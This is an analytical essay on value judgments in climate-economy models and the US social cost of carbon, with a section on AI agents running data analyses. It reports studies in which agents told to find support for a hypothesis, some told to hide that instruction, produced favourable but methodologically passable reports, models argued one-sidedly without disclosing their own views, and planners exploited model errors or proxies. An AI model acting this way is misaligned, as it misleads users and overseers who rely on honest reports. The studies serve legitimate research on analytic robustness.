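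None of this makes the choice between A and B a moral one. How far output would fall at 6°C is a factual question, even if nobody knows the answer, and an economist who guesses is estimating an economic effect, not judging what later generations deserve. Isaac Levi, another early critic of the argument from inductive risk, similarly distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act.

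She is making a value judgment if she picks curve B because underestimating the damage would be worse than overestimating it. Rudner's argument seems to recommend this. But if an adviser then puts her curve into a model that already gives extra weight to disasters, as a high elasticity of marginal utility does, the same caution counts twice, and the adviser has no way of knowing. Jeffrey's division of labour is therefore still a good rule for damage functions, even though nobody can follow it perfectly. The economist should give her best guess, with its uncertainty, and leave the caution to whoever makes the decision.

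Even estimates of physical inputs such as climate sensitivity involve value judgments. *How do value-judgements enter model-based assessments of climate sensitivity?* finds them at every step of the estimate. But the term there includes preferences for certain qualities in a research method as well as ethical views about the consequences of error, so some steps may involve no moral judgment.

### What the models are good for

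Frisch (2013), in *Modeling climate policies*, raises three objections to integrated assessment models (IAMs). They are very sensitive to conjectures that have no evidence behind them about how economies would respond to a changed climate. They contain simplifications that nobody can justify empirically. And some of their assumptions express the modeller's values. He concludes that IAMs may be useful as "toy models", but that using them to find the best policy is highly problematic.

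Only the last objection is about values. The other two would apply even if everyone shared the same morality. They also seem stronger, because a modeller can rerun a model with other people's values but can't make up for missing evidence that way.

In *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary*, Beck (2017) interviewed and observed people who build integrated assessment models (IAMs). Theory and observation influenced the modellers' choices, but so did technical limits, scarce resources, career considerations, politics, and the inertia of earlier versions. The modellers recognised that some of their choices were partly normative. Beck still considers IAMs useful, though imperfect, and argues that people should judge a model by its fitness for a purpose rather than by whether it is free of values.

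Her findings weaken the simple division between facts and values. A modeller who keeps an old equation because replacing it would take a year is following neither the evidence nor a moral judgment about future generations. Many assumptions that decide a policy may have entered the model this way.

Frisch and Beck disagree less than it seems, because whether a model is fit for use depends on the purpose. Schaumann (2023), in *What to expect of integrated assessment models*, considers DICE useful for studying the effects of different assumptions but not for quantitative guidance. The reruns by Hänsel and colleagues used it mainly to study assumptions. But a government that stops optimising still puts a value on cutting emissions. If it approves a rule that costs $60 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided and rejects one that costs $100, and climate is the only benefit, it has valued avoiding a ton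 at somewhere between $60 and $100.

### Removing carbon later

Some IAMs calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target, and many of their scenarios assume that people will later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The main methods are planting forests and burning crops for energy while burying the carbon dioxide. In one set of scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C, people remove 150 to 1,200 billion tons this century, compared with yearly emissions of about 35 billion tons. Most scenarios have relied on energy crops to remove 5 to 15 billion tons a year by 2050, while an expert assessment put the sustainable amount at 0.5 to 5 billion.

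How much carbon dioxide people will be able to remove is a factual question, but critics apply the argument from inductive risk to it. If modellers assume too much removal, emissions that nobody can undo stay high for decades, and later generations and poor countries suffer most. If modellers assume too little, today's rich countries spend more than they needed to. The critics consider the first mistake much worse, so they want strong evidence before a model relies on removal. Many modellers think including the technology is neutral, because if they left it out, their own values would determine the result. The philosopher Dominic Lenzi adds that scientists genuinely disagree about whether the technology is feasible, and he puts the burden of proof on the critics.

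A small example suggests that both sides have part of the answer. Suppose that cutting emissions now costs 30, while waiting costs 10 if removal works and 100 if it fails. Removal has a 70 percent chance of working. A modeller who simply assumes the likelier outcome will recommend waiting, because 10 is less than 30. But the expected cost of waiting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, so cutting now is better. Waiting becomes the better choice only when the chance of success exceeds 78 percent. (The formula for inductive risk gives the same threshold, because wrongly relying on removal costs an extra 70 and wrongly ignoring it costs an extra 20.)

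The modeller reversed the recommendation without changing any values, by rounding a 70 percent chance that carbon removal works up to 100. Many integrated assessment models (IAMs) do something similar, because they assume a planner with perfect foresight who knows that removal will work. The critics are therefore right that the assumption isn't neutral. Including the chance of failure in the model may be a better remedy than making the model deliberately pessimistic, because it makes explicit how the harm from each mistake affects the result.

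Discounting also makes removal look attractive. At 5 percent, a typical rate in these models, removal that costs $1 billion in 50 years' time counts as only $87 million today. Cutting the rate to 2 percent roughly halves the amount of removal the models use. Their use of removal may look like optimism about technology, but it is partly an effect of the discount rate.

### Whose values should count?

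The philosopher Kristen Intemann argues that value judgments in climate modelling are legitimate when they serve democratically endorsed aims, whether or not scientists could have avoided them. For example, modellers sometimes have to choose between a model that reproduces long-term rainfall patterns well and one that is better at week-to-week extremes. If the public mainly needs warning of monsoon floods, modellers have a good reason to prefer the second. But it would be illegitimate to avoid alarming people by discarding evidence that a stretch of coast will become uninhabitable, because that serves neither knowledge nor the people who live there.

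This works well for deciding what to measure. Voters can reasonably ask for a model of floods instead of average rainfall, but a vote can't determine how many floods there will be. Deciding who gets a say is harder. Intemann wants representation for the people likely to be affected, who in climate policy include foreigners and people not yet born. She accepts that it is often unclear who could legitimately speak for such groups.

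### The American social cost of carbon

American agencies began to use the social cost of carbon in 2008, and in 2010 a working group set up by the Obama administration published a common set of estimates. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives these figures, all per ton of carbon dioxide:

| Estimate | Whose losses count | Discount rate | Social cost |
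|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, for emissions in 2030 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $50 (2007 dollars) |
| 2019, for a rule on power plants | Americans' | 3% | $8 (2016 dollars) |
| The same | Americans' | 7% | $1 |
| 2021, for emissions in 2030 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $89 (2020 dollars) |
| 2023, for emissions in 2030 | Everyone's | 2.5% | $140 (2020 dollars) |
| The same | Everyone's | 1.5% | $380 |

The figure rose from $50 to $89 without any change in the discount rate or in whose losses counted. Inflation accounted for about $11 of the increase, and the rest came from newer versions of the underlying models, which the working group adopted in 2013.

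The first Trump administration used similar models but counted only American losses. At a 3 percent discount rate, the Obama-era method gives $51 for a ton emitted in 2020, according to the Cato Institute, while the 2019 estimate at the same rate was $8. Deciding whose losses count therefore accounts for a roughly sixfold difference. Raising the rate to 7 percent reduced the estimate from $8 to $1. Cato blames much of the official figure's volatility on discount rates, but the change in rate accounts for only $7 of this $50 fall.

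Counting only Americans requires factual assumptions as well as an ethical choice. Climate damage abroad can harm Americans, and American emission cuts may persuade other countries to cut theirs. Someone who cares only about Americans could therefore support using the global figure if she expects enough cooperation in return.

In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the estimate for a ton emitted in 2020 from $51 to $190, a factor of 3.7, and lowered the main discount rate from 3 to 2 percent. At a constant rate of 2.5 percent, the estimate in the table rises from $89 to $140, a factor of 1.6. If the same factor applies to emissions in 2020, the lower rate accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.4. This split is rough because the two changes interact and the EPA also revised its method of discounting. But Cato seems right that discounting accounted for most of the increase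 this time.

Officials had taken the 3 percent rate from average returns on government bonds between 1973 and 2003, after inflation, and they lowered it because those returns had fallen to about 2 percent. They saw this as updating a measurement. Cato calls the discount rate a "purely ethical choice", and on that view the fall in bond returns was no reason to change it. Anyone who classifies the change as one of evidence or of values must first take a side in the old dispute about what can be concluded from market returns.

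The second Trump administration disbanded the working group in January 2025 and withdrew its estimates. In May, Clark (2025), the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. He told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Even if the courts make them quantify emissions, he wrote, they should not put a monetary value on the harm, because the uncertainties are "too great". The uncertainties he lists include economic growth, population, technology, the discount rate, and whether emissions are changing the climate at all.

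This is a decision about how much evidence is enough, so the argument from inductive risk applies to it directly. Clark worries that highly uncertain figures would mislead people if agencies compared them with more concrete costs. He is right about several of the uncertainties, including how hard it is to forecast growth and damages. But an agency that leaves the harm out of its total has in effect valued it at zero, which is lower than the smallest figure in the table. Uncertainty is a good reason to report a range rather than leave the harm out.

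In February 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the 2009 finding that such gases endanger public health and welfare. Its central argument was legal, since it no longer thinks the Clean Air Act lets it regulate vehicles because of global climate change (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*, 2026). A higher social cost of carbon therefore might not have changed the decision, but the estimates of costs and benefits still show how much omissions matter. Officials claimed that the repeal would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026), in *EPA's Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory 'Savings'*, found that this figure leaves out all the benefits of the standards, and that by one of the agency's own calculations the repeal could cost billions.

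The agency's 2024 analyses found that the standards would bring net benefits. Its 2026 analysis found net benefits from removing them in three of four scenarios, but left out the health effects of other air pollutants. The Congressional Research Service warns that the analyses are hard to compare directly. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that the repeal will cost Americans more than $700 billion over 25 years.

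By Intemann's standard, an elected government has some claim to decide that only American losses count, although the people it excludes had no say. Its mandate doesn't entitle it to decide how large those losses are. Leaving out the climate harm to Americans doesn't serve even the administration's own aim of putting American interests first.

### What a label should record

Factual questions can still be separated from ethical ones. Economic growth, climate damage and the feasibility of carbon removal are factual questions because observation could in principle settle them, whereas how much to discount welfare merely because it comes later (pure time preference) is an ethical question because observation couldn't settle it. But an assumption about a factual question can still reflect value judgments. A modeller may have chosen it out of caution, for convenience, or because an official decided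 that the evidence wasn't good enough.

A useful label would therefore record both what an assumption is about and why the modeller, whether a person or an AI, chose it:

| Assumption | What it is about | Why someone might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference of 0.1% | Ethics | Date of birth shouldn't matter |
| Growth of 2% a year | Fact | It matches the past average |
| Output halves at 6°C | Fact | Underestimating damage would be worse |
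| Large-scale carbon removal after 2050 | Fact | It makes the target cheaper to meet |
| Discount rate of 2% | Mixed | It matches returns on government bonds |
| No monetary value for climate harm | Fact, in effect set to zero | The estimates seem too uncertain |

The last column shows how to challenge each choice. New growth data would be a good reason to revise the second row, but they wouldn't persuade someone who chose the third row out of caution. That person should also give the best guess they would have made without that caution, so that readers who weigh the two mistakes differently can adjust for it themselves.

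## Does the same thing happen when an AI does the analysis?

AI agents now carry out whole statistical analyses on their own, from cleaning the data to writing the report. Several experiments in 2026 tested how much their conclusions depend on choices that the data don't settle, and found a dependence much like that among human researchers. But these experiments concern findings of fact, and there is less evidence about what happens when an AI turns such findings into a recommendation.

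Human analysts are a useful comparison. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, using the original data. Only 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result, within a set tolerance.

### Thousands of analysts, three datasets

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents three questions, each with its own dataset. Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? Do programmers take longer with AI assistance? Do the political labels of people who watch more television news match their policy views more closely? The agents ran on two versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen. The researchers fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate, so disagreements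 between agents couldn't come from estimating different things.

Each agent also had one of five personas. One was neutral, one suspected the hypothesis was false, and one was already convinced it was true. Another was told to search for the strongest defensible evidence for the hypothesis. The last was told the same thing more bluntly, and was also told "Do not mention this anywhere in your report."

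Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test, read the full record of each run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong target quantity or other serious faults. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed a larger share of its own runs than of any other model's, which could reflect better work or leniency towards a familiar style.

The analyses that passed the audit still disagreed. On television news, some found a positive effect and others a negative one, depending on choices such as how many control variables the agent included and how it combined election years. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis also differed between the most sceptical persona and the one with the bluntest orders, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. The audit narrowed these gaps but didn't eliminate them.

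The 66 points don't measure hidden bias, because that persona was told to produce support by any means. The share of its runs that passed the audit matters more. The auditor rejected 57 percent of its runs, compared with 23 percent of the neutral persona's. Someone who received one of the other 43 percent would have a methodologically acceptable report and, if the agent had obeyed, no hint of the instruction behind it.

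Expecting a result mattered much less than being told to look for support for it. The sceptical and convinced personas, which had no such instruction, differed only modestly.

### Can a stated belief change the result?

Later experiments contradict this last point. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposite beliefs about four questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They did not ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round, and then chose one of the hundred models for its report.

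After the first round, the two camps had nearly identical estimates. The estimates diverged over the next nine rounds, and the agents' final choices widened the gap. On immigration, the gap reached 72 percent of that between human research teams with opposing views. The logs show how two agents diverged after finding almost the same slightly negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them.

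An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 percent of the reports, and most human reviewers found none in 78 percent of a sample of 40. The camps' results differed even when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) put the same immigration question to two agents, 20 times each. A stated anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. However, when explicitly instructed to look for support, one agent, Claude Code, gave favourable verdicts 90 percent of the time, up from 10 percent, though its estimates hardly moved. It mostly left out the rule that would have tied its verdict to its estimates.

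The set-ups may explain part of the disagreement. The agents in the ten-round experiment had to pick a single model for their reports, which gave a belief an obvious way to influence the result, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues counted every model an agent ran. This can't be the whole explanation, because the two camps had already diverged before they picked one. The studies also used different language models. For now, a stated belief seems to matter in some set-ups and not in others, and an instruction to find support seems more dangerous.

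### What the agents disagreed about

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) looked for the choices behind such disagreements. In a pilot study, they gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data (about 7 billion rows) for a large American share fund and six hypotheses about how the market had changed. The table shows how widely the agents' estimates varied, in percentage points of change per year, and which choice explained the most variance.

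| What the agents estimated | Range of the middle half | Most influential choice | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.7 | Count dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | 0.4 | Use logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| How much trades move the price | 10.3 | Which measure to use | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.5 | Use logarithms or plain values | 21% |
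| Market efficiency | 2.4 | Ignore or keep minus signs | 17% |
| What dealers earn on a trade | 5.3 | How to weight the trades | 14% |

Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent. Both can be right, because fewer shares can be worth more money when the price rises. The estimates differed by as much as 10.7 percentage points overall, but by a quarter of a point or less among agents that made the same choice. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but it couldn't discover from the data whether "volume" means dollars or shares.

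The 95 percent is an extreme case. For three of the six hypotheses, no single choice explained much more than a fifth of the variance. But a minor choice can reverse a result. Some agents judged market efficiency by how strongly successive returns are correlated. Those that ignored minus signs found a typical rise of 1.6 percent a year, while those that kept them found a fall of 0.6 percent.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on every report and let the agents revise their work. Many did, and 42 percent changed their measure. But their estimates moved away from the middle one slightly more often than towards it, and the spread stayed almost the same.

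Every agent then saw the five top-rated reports. Where agents settled on the same measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99 percent, but largely through imitation. For volume, 87 percent of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. If the agents had learned from the reports which measure was better, they should have switched in the same direction.

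### Checking published papers

The pilot suggested that extra analysts mostly rediscover the same few choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a procedure that lists the choices once and runs many defensible combinations of them, which is a form of multiverse analysis. Different agents do the following jobs, and none checks its own work:

1. Reproduce the published result from the authors' data. Nothing else starts until this succeeds.
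2. List the choices that the authors could have made differently, which produced 138 to 266 options per paper.
3. Rate each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and choose the test of statistical significance before anyone sees a new estimate.
4. Write code that runs the selected combinations.
5. Review that code. Across ten papers, the reviewers found five errors serious enough to stop the work and about 40 other major ones.
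6. Compare the decisive choices with what the authors wrote about them, and write the report.

The median cost was $56 and about three hours of agent time per paper. Gao and Xiao applied the procedure to ten papers from a leading management journal, which they keep anonymous, and obtained 1,755 estimates. The agents reproduced every paper's original result. A conclusion "survives" a combination if the estimate still has the published sign and is statistically significant. Five of the papers show the variety:

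| Paper | Same sign as published | Conclusion survives | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment |
| A | 100% | 30% | The definition of the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | How to group observations when calculating uncertainty |
| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether units already treated can serve as a comparison |

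In paper A, the conclusion survives in 58 percent of the combinations that use the paper's own definition of the outcome and in 2 percent of those that use an alternative. But every estimate is positive, so the direction of the effect looks secure, though its size and significance don't. A low survival rate can also result from a small sample, and a high one can be misleading. The conclusion of paper J survives in 47 percent of combinations, but almost all of those also show an "effect" before the treatment began.

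In five of the ten papers, the authors explicitly assured readers of robustness that their own data did not support. One team wrote that the results were similar without a certain group of treated cases. When the agents removed that group, the estimate fell to about zero. Another wrote that grouping observations at the level of treatment made no difference, but every headline estimate lost significance when the agents grouped them that way. The papers discussed many other influential choices little or not at all. Gao and Xiao do not accuse anyone of misconduct. Ten papers, not all chosen at random, can't show how common such problems are.

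The procedure also makes assumptions that can decide its verdicts. When Gao and Xiao repeated it with a model from another developer, only six of the ten overall verdicts matched. For paper H, the original run chose a significance test based on redrawing the study's random assignment, and no combination survived. The second model preferred the kind of test that paper H uses, and 38 percent survived. For paper I, survival rose from 10 to 46 percent because the second model never proposed controlling for an existing trend. Still, the procedure improves on an ordinary robustness section because an agent has to record its choice of test before it can know which answer the test will support.

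### Choices missing from the checklist

Any such check covers only the choices that somebody lists. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) tried to recover the choices from the code instead. They took 204 of the AI analyses of red cards from Bertran's experiment, and 19 by human teams, and had language models identify each decision in the code and group the alternatives.

Bertran and his co-authors had classified the agents' decisions with a fixed list. The list had no counterpart for 60 percent of the decisions that came up most often in the code, including several that more than half of the analysts had faced. An auditor who varied everything on the list would have missed all of these decisions.

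About 7 to 9 percent of decisions also appeared in the code but nowhere in the written reports. This figure is rough, because it about doubled when a different language model did the reading. Balaji and colleagues also found that the method of estimating standard errors, which few readers would think to ask about, had the strongest association with the final verdict on referees. The association doesn't establish a cause, because analysts who differ on one choice tend to differ on others. The evidence also comes from a single dataset.

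### From findings to recommendations

None of these agents had to recommend a policy, so applying the results to moral advice is an inference. Suppose a company wants only to save its programmers time, and asks an AI agent whether to give them an AI assistant. The agent analyses some data and recommends the assistant if it seems to save time. Bertran's agents disagreed about whether an assistant slows programmers down, even when they used the same data to estimate the same quantity. Agents that based their advice on such analyses could therefore give opposite recommendations while sharing the same goal.

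The inference is strongest for agents that calculate before they advise. It is weaker when one option is so much better that no defensible estimate would change the ranking, and weaker still for a chatbot that answers without calculating anything. The chatbot's answers may also depend on factual assumptions, but not on a choice about how to run a regression.

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, six times for each country. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent of the Spanish budget, while European countries typically spend 40 to 45 percent of theirs. They gave housing 8.7 percent, compared with a typical 2 percent.

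Actual spending isn't necessarily right, so a model might reasonably favour housing. The comparison also exaggerates the shortfall in pensions, because the reference figures leave little room for education, which is one of the twelve areas. But that exaggeration can't explain why housing gets four times its usual share. Taken literally, the Spanish allocation would remove roughly $100 billion a year from pensions. Anyone who recommends this has to make an assumption about whether the government can withdraw from its existing commitments.

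We can't tell from the allocations alone whether the models gave less weight to pensioners or were wrong about what pensions cost. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing is more prominent than pensions. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. GPT-4o typically justified an item by saying that a certain number of billions "ensures" some result, which is a factual claim about what the money would achieve.

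Carbon prices raise the same difficulty. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) asked language models what a ton of carbon dioxide costs society and what it should cost. Most answers lay between €50 and €200. Germany's environment agency puts the damage at €300 with a pure time preference of 1 percent. A model that answers €80 may be discounting the future more heavily or assuming less damage. It may also be repeating something close to the price of a European emissions permit, which averaged €73 in 2025 and doesn't measure harm.

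### Do models state what they assume?

*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) is the most direct test. It covers risk prediction in child welfare, health care and employment. A child-welfare agency, for example, wants to know which children would come to harm if it did nothing. The researchers told language models to build the prediction from past cases in which nobody intervened.

This works only if cases with and without intervention are comparable once the analyst has allowed for the recorded facts, and if every kind of case sometimes went without intervention. If social workers stepped in whenever something unrecorded alarmed them, the remaining cases would make children with similar records look safer than they are. The agency could then leave a child in danger because the analyst assumed the old cases were comparable.

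AI models often leave key assumptions unstated, but this is avoidable. Among responses that otherwise set up the prediction correctly, an initial set of models named at least one key assumption in only 2.4 percent, and a set of frontier models did so in 21.1 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 named at least one in 29 of its 30 child-welfare responses, compared with 25 of 120 for the other frontier models combined.

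Models can also fail to disclose their own positions. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, made six models choose a side on 220 contested questions, then described a user who leaned one way and wanted help thinking the question through. Of the replies that argued one-sidedly against the user's position, 85 percent did not disclose that the model had a view of its own. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed its view in 42 percent of such replies, and Muse Glimmer in none. The experiment tested whether models disclose opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they disclose factual assumptions.

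When an AI answers a philosophical question, the hidden assumption may be about what the question means. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that, asked whether we should fear death, replies that fear is natural but not useful. The reply assumes the consequentialist premise that the right attitude is the one with the best effects. A user who thinks fear can be fitting even when it does no good would reject that premise. The example doesn't show how often models do this.

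### Agents that search inside a model

An AI can also learn to make policy inside a simulation. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a score and learns to choose actions that score well. If the simulation is an IAM, the score is the IAM's value for the predicted outcome, so the agent learns the model's assumptions along with its goal. An agent that learned perfectly in the original DICE-2016 would accept much more warming than one that learned in the version updated by Hänsel and colleagues, even with the same ethical assumptions.

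An economist can read the damage function in DICE, but in a trained agent the same assumption affects thousands or millions of unlabelled numerical weights. Changing the assumption means retraining the agent.

*GCAM-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for climate policies, uses proxies for a policy's cost and its effects on different groups. An agent that searches hard enough may find policies that improve these proxies without improving the outcomes people care about.

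Errors in the simulation create a similar problem, known as model exploitation. Suppose a planner has to learn what it costs to cut emissions from past cuts, none of which was deeper than 30 percent. Let the true cost, as a percentage of output, be 10 times the cube of the fraction cut. The planner fits a straight line instead, and predicts a cost of 0.9 times the fraction. Up to 30 percent, the line is never wrong by more than about 0.1 percent of output, so it looks excellent against the records. If the benefit is 4 times the fraction cut, the planner compares options like these:

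| Emissions cut | Benefit | Predicted cost | True cost | Predicted net gain | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 37% | 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 4.0 | 0.90 | 10 | 3.1 | −6.0 |

The best policy is a cut of about 37 percent. The planner chooses 100 percent, expecting a gain of 3.1 percent of output, but causes a loss of 6 percent. If it had been wrong about damage instead of cost, it could just as easily have cut too little.

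In the optimizer's curse, the options are fixed and one happens to look better than it is because of an error. Here the planner can design its own options, so its search leads it towards those the model overrates most. Conventional optimisation can have the same problem. Physics errors in DICE-2016, for example, distorted the warming forecast mainly under the policy that was optimal in the model. A model can therefore pass every test under familiar conditions and still fail under the policy a planner uses it to choose.

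### When AI systems agree

A user might reasonably trust advice more when several AI systems agree on it, but how much more depends on why they agree. All 150 Claude agents in the pilot by Gao and Xiao used the same kind of regression to estimate trends. In the earlier human study, 58 percent of teams used relative changes instead, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents' choice. Someone who saw only the agents' reports wouldn't have known that most human teams used a different method.

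Models from the same developer can favour different measures. For market efficiency, every Claude Opus agent chose one family of measures, while 87 percent of Claude Sonnet agents chose another. Gao and Xiao also tried 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. The middle half of the Codex agents' estimates spanned only 1.7 points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone using only Codex agents would have seen almost all of them agree that volume had fallen.

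Using models from several developers helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. In the budget study, all four models gave housing much more than its usual share in both countries. The correlations between their budgets are weaker evidence, because any two budgets that put most of their money into the same few large items will correlate strongly. The allocations of Claude and DeepSeek, one American and one Chinese, had a correlation of 0.99 for Spain, but GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.80 even though GPT-4o gave pensions 8 percent and Claude gave them 26 percent.

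Shared errors reduce the value of extra opinions, just as correlated regions did in the Kotz data. If the systems' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging 100 systems removes about as much error as averaging two independent ones. The experiments don't establish the correlation for policy advice, and it surely varies with the question. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex used as wide a range of methods as human teams did on immigration, so agents don't always converge on one approach.

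Agents can also agree for a good reason, such as a question that leaves little doubt about what to measure. On one such question, Claude and Codex agents both found that the gap between quoted buying and selling prices shrank by a typical 6.2 percent a year. One way to tell this kind of agreement from agreement that comes from a shared default is to make some agents depart from the default and see whether they still agree. The one Codex agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 5.8 percent a year, close to what the Claude agents had found with the same measure.

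## What kind of sensitivity analysis exposes a deciding assumption?

A sensitivity analysis tests how much a result changes when its assumptions change. Making a few AI agents depart from a shared default, to see whether they still agree, is a small example. Economists and officials have run such tests on their models for decades, but they usually change one assumption at a time, which can miss the assumptions that decide a recommendation.

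### The test that Stern's team ran

Stern's team answered Nordhaus and other critics with a sensitivity analysis, now available as *Technical Annex to Postscript* (Stern, 2014). The team held that the case for strong action survived except when the analysis combined a high pure time preference with a count of the harm that left out health and the environment.

Andrea Saltelli and D'Hombres, his colleague at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, disagreed in a 2010 paper, *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*. Saltelli (2011) explains in *Sensitivity auditing*, a talk for Commission officials, that they reconstructed the team's analysis and found that it left out combinations of assumptions. The estimated loss also varied widely across the combinations it did include. They thought Stern should have admitted that the results change a lot when the assumptions change. They also criticised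 Nordhaus, because he and Stern both argued from highly uncertain numbers as if they were precise.

In *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*, Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) fault everyone in the Stern-Nordhaus dispute for changing one input at a time. *When All Models Are Wrong*, which Saltelli co-wrote for Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes Stern's team for running its tests only after Nordhaus had attacked the discount rate. By then, readers could wonder why the team had chosen its assumptions.

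The team had already replied to similar criticism. Formal models took up one of the 13 chapters in the first half of the Review, and the team denied that any objection overturned its basic conclusion that acting costs much less than not acting.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things: the size of the loss from warming and whether to cut emissions. Stern put the cost of cutting emissions at around 1 percent of output. If the estimated loss from warming ranged from 2 to 30 percent, the estimate would depend heavily on the assumptions, but the recommendation to cut emissions would hold because even the lowest loss exceeds the cost. Saltelli and D'Hombres therefore had a strong case against any precise figure for the loss, but to overturn the recommendation they also needed a defensible combination of assumptions under which the loss falls below the cost. The exception that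 Stern's team reported suggests where to look for one, and it requires two changes at once.

### One input at a time

Suppose a measure costs 1 and its benefit is a × b, where a is the amount of harm it prevents and b is the value of preventing each unit. Its net benefit is ab − 1. The best guess for each is 0.6, but either could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2.

| Net benefit | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 | b = 1.2 |
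|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3 | −0.91 | −0.82 | −0.73 | −0.64 |
| a = 0.6 | −0.82 | −0.64 | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| a = 0.9 | −0.73 | −0.46 | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| a = 1.2 | −0.64 | −0.28 | +0.08 | +0.44 |

An analyst who changes one input at a time sees only the row and the column that pass through 0.6. Every result there is negative, so she reports that the measure fails under all her tests. But if both inputs are high, it passes easily. If a and b are independent and every value in their ranges is equally likely, the measure passes in about 9 percent of cases. (The area where ab exceeds 1 is 0.44 − ln 1.44, or about 0.075, out of a total of 0.81.)

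Raising either input alone adds 0.36 to the result. Adding both effects to the base result would give +0.08, so in this example the analyst could have suspected a reversal from her own tests. Raising both inputs together actually gives +0.44, because the extra harm prevented is also worth more per unit. The additional 0.36 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both inputs change. Starting from the middle of the range wouldn't have helped her, since 1.2 × 0.75 is still only 0.9.

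Testing one input at a time misses a larger share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. Saltelli pictures the possible values of two inputs as a square. Tests that move one input at a time from the centre stay within the largest circle that fits in the square, and that circle covers 79 percent of the area. With three inputs, the sphere inside the cube fills 52 percent of the volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent share is about 0.25 percent. Nearly all the rest consists of combinations in which several inputs are far from their central values at once.

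This argument overstates the danger for a model in which most inputs hardly matter. If only three of fifty inputs affect the result, the cube is the better picture. But an analyst can't safely assume in advance that most inputs hardly matter. Espagne and colleagues needed 15,625 runs to cover every combination when they compared Stern and Nordhaus, whereas changing one input at a time would have taken 25.

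### Sharing out the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the uncertain inputs together and measures how much each one contributes to the spread in results. The analyst gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws thousands of random combinations, and runs the model on each combination.

The usual measures are Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the result. *Solving stochastic climate-economy models* (2024) distinguishes two kinds. An input's first-order index is its own contribution to the variance, and its total-order index also includes its interactions with other inputs. For a result Y and independent inputs, the formulas are:

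first-order index of a = Var(E[Y | a]) / Var(Y)

total-order index of a = E[Var(Y | every input except a)] / Var(Y)

The first is the average share of the variance that would disappear if someone learned the true value of a. The second is the average share that would remain if someone learned everything except a.

In the example, a and b each have a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.0675. For a given a, the average net benefit is 0.75a − 1, and its variance is 0.75² × 0.0675, or about 0.038. The same goes for b. The interaction adds 0.0675², or about 0.0046, which brings the total variance to about 0.0805. So each input alone explains about 47 percent of the variance and the interaction about 6 percent. The total-order index is about 53 percent for each input. (The two totals add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction.)

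The number of runs can be an obstacle in a large model. Anderson and colleagues note that calculating sensitivity directly from the definitions takes N × n² runs, where N is the sample size and n is the number of inputs. With 10,000 samples and 51 inputs, that is 26 million runs. A better design takes N × (n + 2), or 530,000, and Anderson and colleagues' method needs only the original 10,000.

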